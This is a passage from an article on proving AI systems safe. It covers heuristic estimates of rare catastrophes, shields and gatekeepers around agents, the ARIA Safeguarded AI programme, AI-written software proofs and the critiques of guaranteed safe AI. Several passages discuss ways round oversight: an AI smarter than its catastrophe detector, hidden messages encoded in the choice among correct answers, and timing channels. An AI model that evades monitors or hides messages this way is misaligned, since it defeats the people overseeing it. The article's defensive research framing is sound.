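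The main application of heuristic estimators is to failures too rare to find by sampling. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a model M and a second network C that outputs 1 when M does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to use an explanation of how both networks work to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over random inputs x, which is the probability that M does something catastrophic.

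In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for networks much simpler than language models. It estimates a ReLU network's average output from its weights, without running the network. Suppose a neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and both inputs follow independent standard normal distributions. The sum is also standard normal, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the average of its ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm also tracks the most important deviations.

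On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy, although the unoptimized program often ran more slowly than sampling. For rare events, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a million to within 30 per cent, using about as much arithmetic as 10,000 samples would need.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. In a trained network, deviations that the algorithm ignores can matter, and ARC expects this case to be much harder. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments on small trained transformers, in which methods that used the weights also beat simple sampling.

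ARC hopes eventually to train models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. This would make it harder for a model to pass by behaving well on every training input, since the estimate depends on the weights and not only on sampled behaviour. But ARC's *Competing with sampling* warns that a model smarter than the detector C could find catastrophic outputs that C fails to recognise. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of how often C detects a catastrophe would then be low.

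### Closing the loop around an agent with tools

The state of an agent that uses tools consists of the context, which is all the text the model currently reads, and everything the tools can affect, such as files, accounts and websites. In one transition, the model samples tokens until it has written a complete action, a tool carries it out, and the software adds the tool's output to the context. A specification might require that no customer record ever leaves the company.

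An inductive proof would need a set of contexts that the agent never leaves and a bound δ on the probability of a forbidden action in each of them. The probability of a forbidden action within T steps is then at most Tδ, so δ has to be very small. Wadhwa and colleagues used a 90 per cent threshold, which corresponds to δ = 0.1. Over 50 actions, the bound is then 5, which gives no information because a probability cannot exceed 1.

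None of the methods can yet supply this one-step bound for a capable agent:

| Method | Largest model tested | Inputs covered | Obstacle to using it as the one-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on attention | Image classifiers with one attention block | Small changes to an image | Deep models and text |
| Search of likely responses | 70 billion parameters | One prompt | All other contexts, and long actions |
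| Markov chain of likely tokens | 7 billion parameters | One prompt | Also ignores unlikely tokens |
| Weighted automata | None | Texts up to a fixed length | Tables too large to build |
| Compact proofs | One-layer transformers | All inputs of a toy task | Errors from unexplained weights |
| Circuit verification | GPT-2 size, modified | 1,280 prompts | The rest of the network |
| Heuristic estimates of random networks | Four hidden layers, untrained | Random inputs, on average | Trained networks, and no proof |

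The search methods work on large models but cover one input at a time, while the methods that cover many inputs work only on small or specially built models. Verifying an agent built on a large model requires covering many inputs, because after the agent reads a 1,000-token web page that anyone could have written, its next context could be any of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to certify a multi-step language-model agent through its weights. In their review of related work, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi similarly found that methods for large language models certify added filters, average behaviour over a set of prompts, or records of what an agent did, but not the worst case of the network's own computation.

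Developers could run the search on the actual context before each action instead of covering every context. This would be slow, since the search takes two minutes for a 32-token response and most agents write much longer actions. Developers also don't need it, because once the model has chosen an action, a program can inspect it and block it if necessary, without proving anything about the network.

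## Proving safety of the surrounding system instead of the network

Developers can make an agent safe without proving anything about its network. They put a filter between the network and the environment and prove that the combination stays safe whatever the network outputs.

In the small loop, an action a moves the state from x to x + a, and the specification is that x stays in [−1, 1]. The filter passes an action if x + a lies in this interval. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that keeps x inside.

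| Network | State | Network's action | Action after the filter | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrained, with weight −2.1 | 1 | −2.1 | −2 | −1 |
| Altered by a rounding error that adds −2 | −0.8 | −2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Random | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1 |

The last three networks would have left the interval immediately without the filter. The filter makes [−1, 1] an inductive invariant for every possible network, so retraining cannot invalidate the proof. The identity condition now applies only to the filter, which is a few lines of code.

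This guarantee is only of the first grade. The retrained agent ends up at −1, where its ReLU outputs zero, and stays there. To guarantee the task as well, the filter could allow only actions that at least halve the distance from zero. Any network would then bring x within 0.1 of zero in four steps, but the filter would already contain a solution to the task, so the network would add little. A filter of this kind is more useful when solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a delivery schedule that meets every deadline.

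The filter also depends on the environment model. If disturbances of up to 0.01 can occur, it has to keep x + a between −0.99 and 0.99. At x = −1 the original network does nothing, so the filter must add 0.01, and a filter that could only block actions would fail. If the filter's measurement of x can also be off by up to 0.05, it has to keep the measured x plus a between −0.94 and 0.94.

### Shields that look ahead

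In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, researchers call such a filter a shield. Most shields have to check more than one step ahead, because an action can be harmless now but make a later accident unavoidable.

The car from the control-envelope example is closing on another car at 10 metres per second. Its network makes a decision once a second, and the car needs 10 metres to brake. If the gap is 25 metres and the network chooses to hold speed, the gap will shrink to 15 metres, which leaves enough room to brake, so the shield allows it. At 15 metres, holding speed would leave only 5, so the shield brakes instead, and the car stops closing with 5 metres left. Checking one decision at a time keeps the car safe indefinitely, because every decision the shield allows leaves enough room to brake.

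Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a general form of this design, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler baseline controller stands by. The verifier only has to prove, over a couple of steps, that the baseline controller could still recover, so the advanced controller doesn't have to be proven safe.

Teuber and colleagues used a similar rule about braking distance, but they proved before deployment that the network always obeys it. A shield needs no such proof, because it enforces the rule while the agent runs. It can also do this during training, when the agent tries many bad actions. A developer who trains an agent with a shield has to keep the shield afterward, because the agent may never have learned to brake on its own.

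The difficulty of building a shield depends on the environment, not the network. The car's shield is the same whether the driver is a network with 100 neurons or a language model. For environments without a convenient formula, designers often work backwards from the unsafe states to find which actions to block, but this becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows. In a random environment, the shield may only be able to limit the probability of failure. It then has to track the total risk, because small risks add up over many steps.

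Agents built on language models often have no obvious baseline controller. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may do more damage than one that continues. A shield would also have to judge each email before the agent sends it, because an email can't be taken back once someone has read it, and no formula defines which emails are harmful.

### Guaranteed safe AI

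Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI in 2024 to apply this idea to much more capable systems. Their framework has three parts. A world model, which serves as the environment model, predicts how each of the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks each output against both before it can affect anything. The program that enforces the verifier's decision is often called a gatekeeper.

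The verifier can prove that a property holds, for instance that two subsystems never run at the same time. It can also prove a bound, such as a probability of at most 1 per cent that a subsystem gets hotter than 15°C. A weaker proof shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computer ran long enough.

Ammann stresses that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can over-approximate the real system, for example by bounding a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its value. It can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's rubber with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody has certified the error of that approximation, so a proof based on it would need a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup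 when they differ.

The framework makes two of the four conditions easier to meet and two harder:

| Condition | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Easier | The proof covers a gatekeeper, which stays the same when developers retrain the AI |
| Computation | Easier | The verifier checks outputs instead of weights, and the AI can supply the proof |
| Model | Harder | The model has to predict the effects of any output, including ones that a hostile AI chose to exploit its errors |
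| Specification | Harder | The AI may search for harmful outputs that the formula allows |

The specification is easier in one respect, because it only has to define which states are unacceptable. Developers can measure usefulness separately. The framework is a way to contain an advanced AI while still getting useful work from it. Ammann says it doesn't aim to shape the AI's goals or intentions, so even complete success would not be a guarantee of the third grade.

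### What became of the ARIA programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy grids and supply chains. The aim was to show that powerful AI could be useful behind a gatekeeper, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy it only that way.

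In late 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. Ammann's second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says the £18 million meant for fine-tuning models went to the tools instead. The programme's page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing application projects continued to their planned end. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

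The two documents give three reasons:

- General-purpose AI improved faster than ARIA had expected, so it made more sense to build tools for those models than to train specialised ones.
- Developers released high-risk models openly. ARIA says this falsified its hypothesis that they might not.
- International agreement on gatekeepers, at least in time to matter, had become less likely.

None of these is a technical failure of the framework, but the third is a serious problem for using gatekeepers to make AI safe in general, because a gatekeeper constrains only the systems that people put behind it. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to uncontained AI systems, for example by verifying critical software.

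According to the new thesis, mistakes would remain possible in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to trust as AI systems write more of the proofs. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to examine them. One open question Ammann lists is how far the benefits of AI for this work depend on the AI itself being aligned and reliable.

### AI-written proofs of software

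Two large projects in late 2026 showed how much AI has reduced the labour of proving software correct.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs that Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem produced about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it unusual inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are about 10 to the power 154 million such inputs, too many for testing to cover.

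The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Claude wrote them in a few weeks, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per test program. Claude also found and patched bugs. Some targets remained unproved.

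In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, list four main properties:

- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, later messages become secret again once the two devices have exchanged new keys.
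- Authentication: a message that appears to come from a contact really does.
- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the secret that the two devices agree on at the start.

In a four-week project, AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define the security properties and the processor's behaviour. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind as saying that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents also flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to re-examine.

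According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover only a small test program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. They leave out key generation and assume the underlying cryptographic functions are secure. Most of the proofs concern attackers without a quantum computer, though a more abstract one covers handshake secrecy against a future quantum attacker. The researchers found no new flaws. When they put two old bugs back, they could prove that each one broke a security theorem, which is good evidence that the specifications aren't trivially satisfied.

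Both teams verified compiled machine code, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate the result. But most servers and laptops don't use RISC-V processors, and the same library compiled for another processor is a different program. The identity condition therefore fails for most users of the 123 libraries unless somebody repeats the proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first step for the more common x86 processors, a proof that covers the whole run of one Linux program.

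An untrusted AI can do most of the work, because a small program can check its proofs and nobody has to read the millions of lines. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Tegmark, mentions a proof checker of only 350 lines of Python.

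### What cheap proofs do not supply

These results make the computation condition much easier to meet for ordinary code, but not the specification and model conditions. Both projects could take most of what they needed for those from earlier human work. OSS-Fuzz already had tests whose expected outcome was "no crash". Cryptographers had defined forward secrecy long before, and chip designers publish what each processor instruction does, but nobody has written anything comparable for an agent that answers email.

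The specifications are also narrower than they may sound. An image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file would satisfy the no-crash property. On Schneier's blog, one commenter objects that a phone's operating system could read a message off the screen before Signal encrypts it. That wouldn't contradict any theorem, because the screen isn't part of the formal model.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck because proofs are now easier to produce. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in this view, but the two projects support it. In one of their examples, from the software around language models, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of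 changes that fixed bugs, including errors that depend on timing. Tolmach and Klaus point out that this shows the method finds bugs but doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

A gatekeeper is an ordinary program, so developers could prove, down to the machine code, that an agent's computer never sends a request to an address outside an approved list. Even with this proof, the list would still block much of what the agent is meant to do, as discussed earlier.

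Code proofs that are easy to produce would also help with neural networks if developers could turn a network into code. In a small example from Tegmark, a recurrent network learned to add binary numbers, a program extracted the algorithm as Python code, and a verifier proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. However, addition has a short exact description, and the proof covers the code, not the network.

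### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson have set out the main objections. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, presented his in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson wrote a critique that Ammann quotes and answers. Steve Omohundro, who wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with Tegmark, replied to Hatfield-Dodds in a comment under Ammann's post.

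| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reason about the weights of a large model (Hatfield-Dodds) | True, but the proof concerns the model's outputs and their effects (Ammann, Omohundro) |
| Proofs about a Mars lander covered its software, not the landing (Dickson) | A cautious model of the physics can be enough, and a monitor can catch its errors (Ammann) |
| Guarantees will last only a short time (Dickson) | A short time is enough if a backup can always take over (Ammann) |
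| Nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof (Dickson) | Cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can link the two (Ammann) |
| AI will help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until it is too late (Dickson) | AI can already help people write models, which people can then check (Ammann) |
| Anybody can turn a tool into an agent by running it in a loop (Hatfield-Dodds) | Infrastructure can refuse any action that comes without a valid proof (Omohundro) |

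The two sides agree about the weights but disagree about what a gatekeeper achieves. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a gatekeeper only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and that researchers would do better to study the threats directly. Ammann answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with this one they are at least written down where others can check them. Being able to check the assumptions is an advantage, but they could still be false.

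In another comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This seems too strong, since the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and a monitor can check whether it is. If the model of the small loop omits the earlier drag of 0.01 per step and x starts at −0.8, a monitor detects the difference after one step, 20 steps before x would leave the interval. If x starts at −1, the first detectable difference is already a violation, so a monitor helps only if the system keeps some distance from the unsafe states.

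Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's account of the approach's scope largely supports this complaint. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify, and well suited to electrical grids and supply chains. She argues that many narrow applications could still add up, and that secure infrastructure limits the damage any AI can do, including uncontained AI. This is a good reason to fund the work, although it doesn't justify expecting proofs about general-purpose agents.

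The argument about DNA synthesis shows how much the difficulty of a proof depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds says proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in biology. Ammann proposes a narrower test of whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover viruses that attack crops. Omohundro says he and Tegmark never meant a machine to judge new sequences. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That version is by far the most realistic because people would make the biological judgments.

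A gatekeeper that checks outputs also has to deal with hidden messages, because a very capable AI might encode something in a correct answer, for instance to manipulate the reader. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If k answers are acceptable, the choice among them can convey log₂ k bits. For example, 20 deliveries with no required order can be scheduled in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so the choice of schedule can convey 61 bits, enough to spell a seven-letter word. One commenter asks how much economically valuable work has a unique, provable answer, and no one in the discussion gives an estimate. Another points out that an AI could also send information by answering some questions faster than others, which a proof about the text of the answer would not rule out.

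In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that its supporters planned to use coming advances in AI-assisted coding and in autoformalisation, the automatic translation of informal statements into formal ones. As one sign of rapid progress, Ammann's response noted that the share of a set of formal mathematics problems that AI systems could solve had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. Less than two years later, AI agents were proving properties of Signal's machine code.

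World models have had no comparable success so far. For an ARIA project on drug supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how it works. AI may speed up this work too, and it already helped write the Signal specifications. But a proof checker cannot reject a wrong model of a supply chain the way it rejects a wrong proof, so people still have to find the errors.
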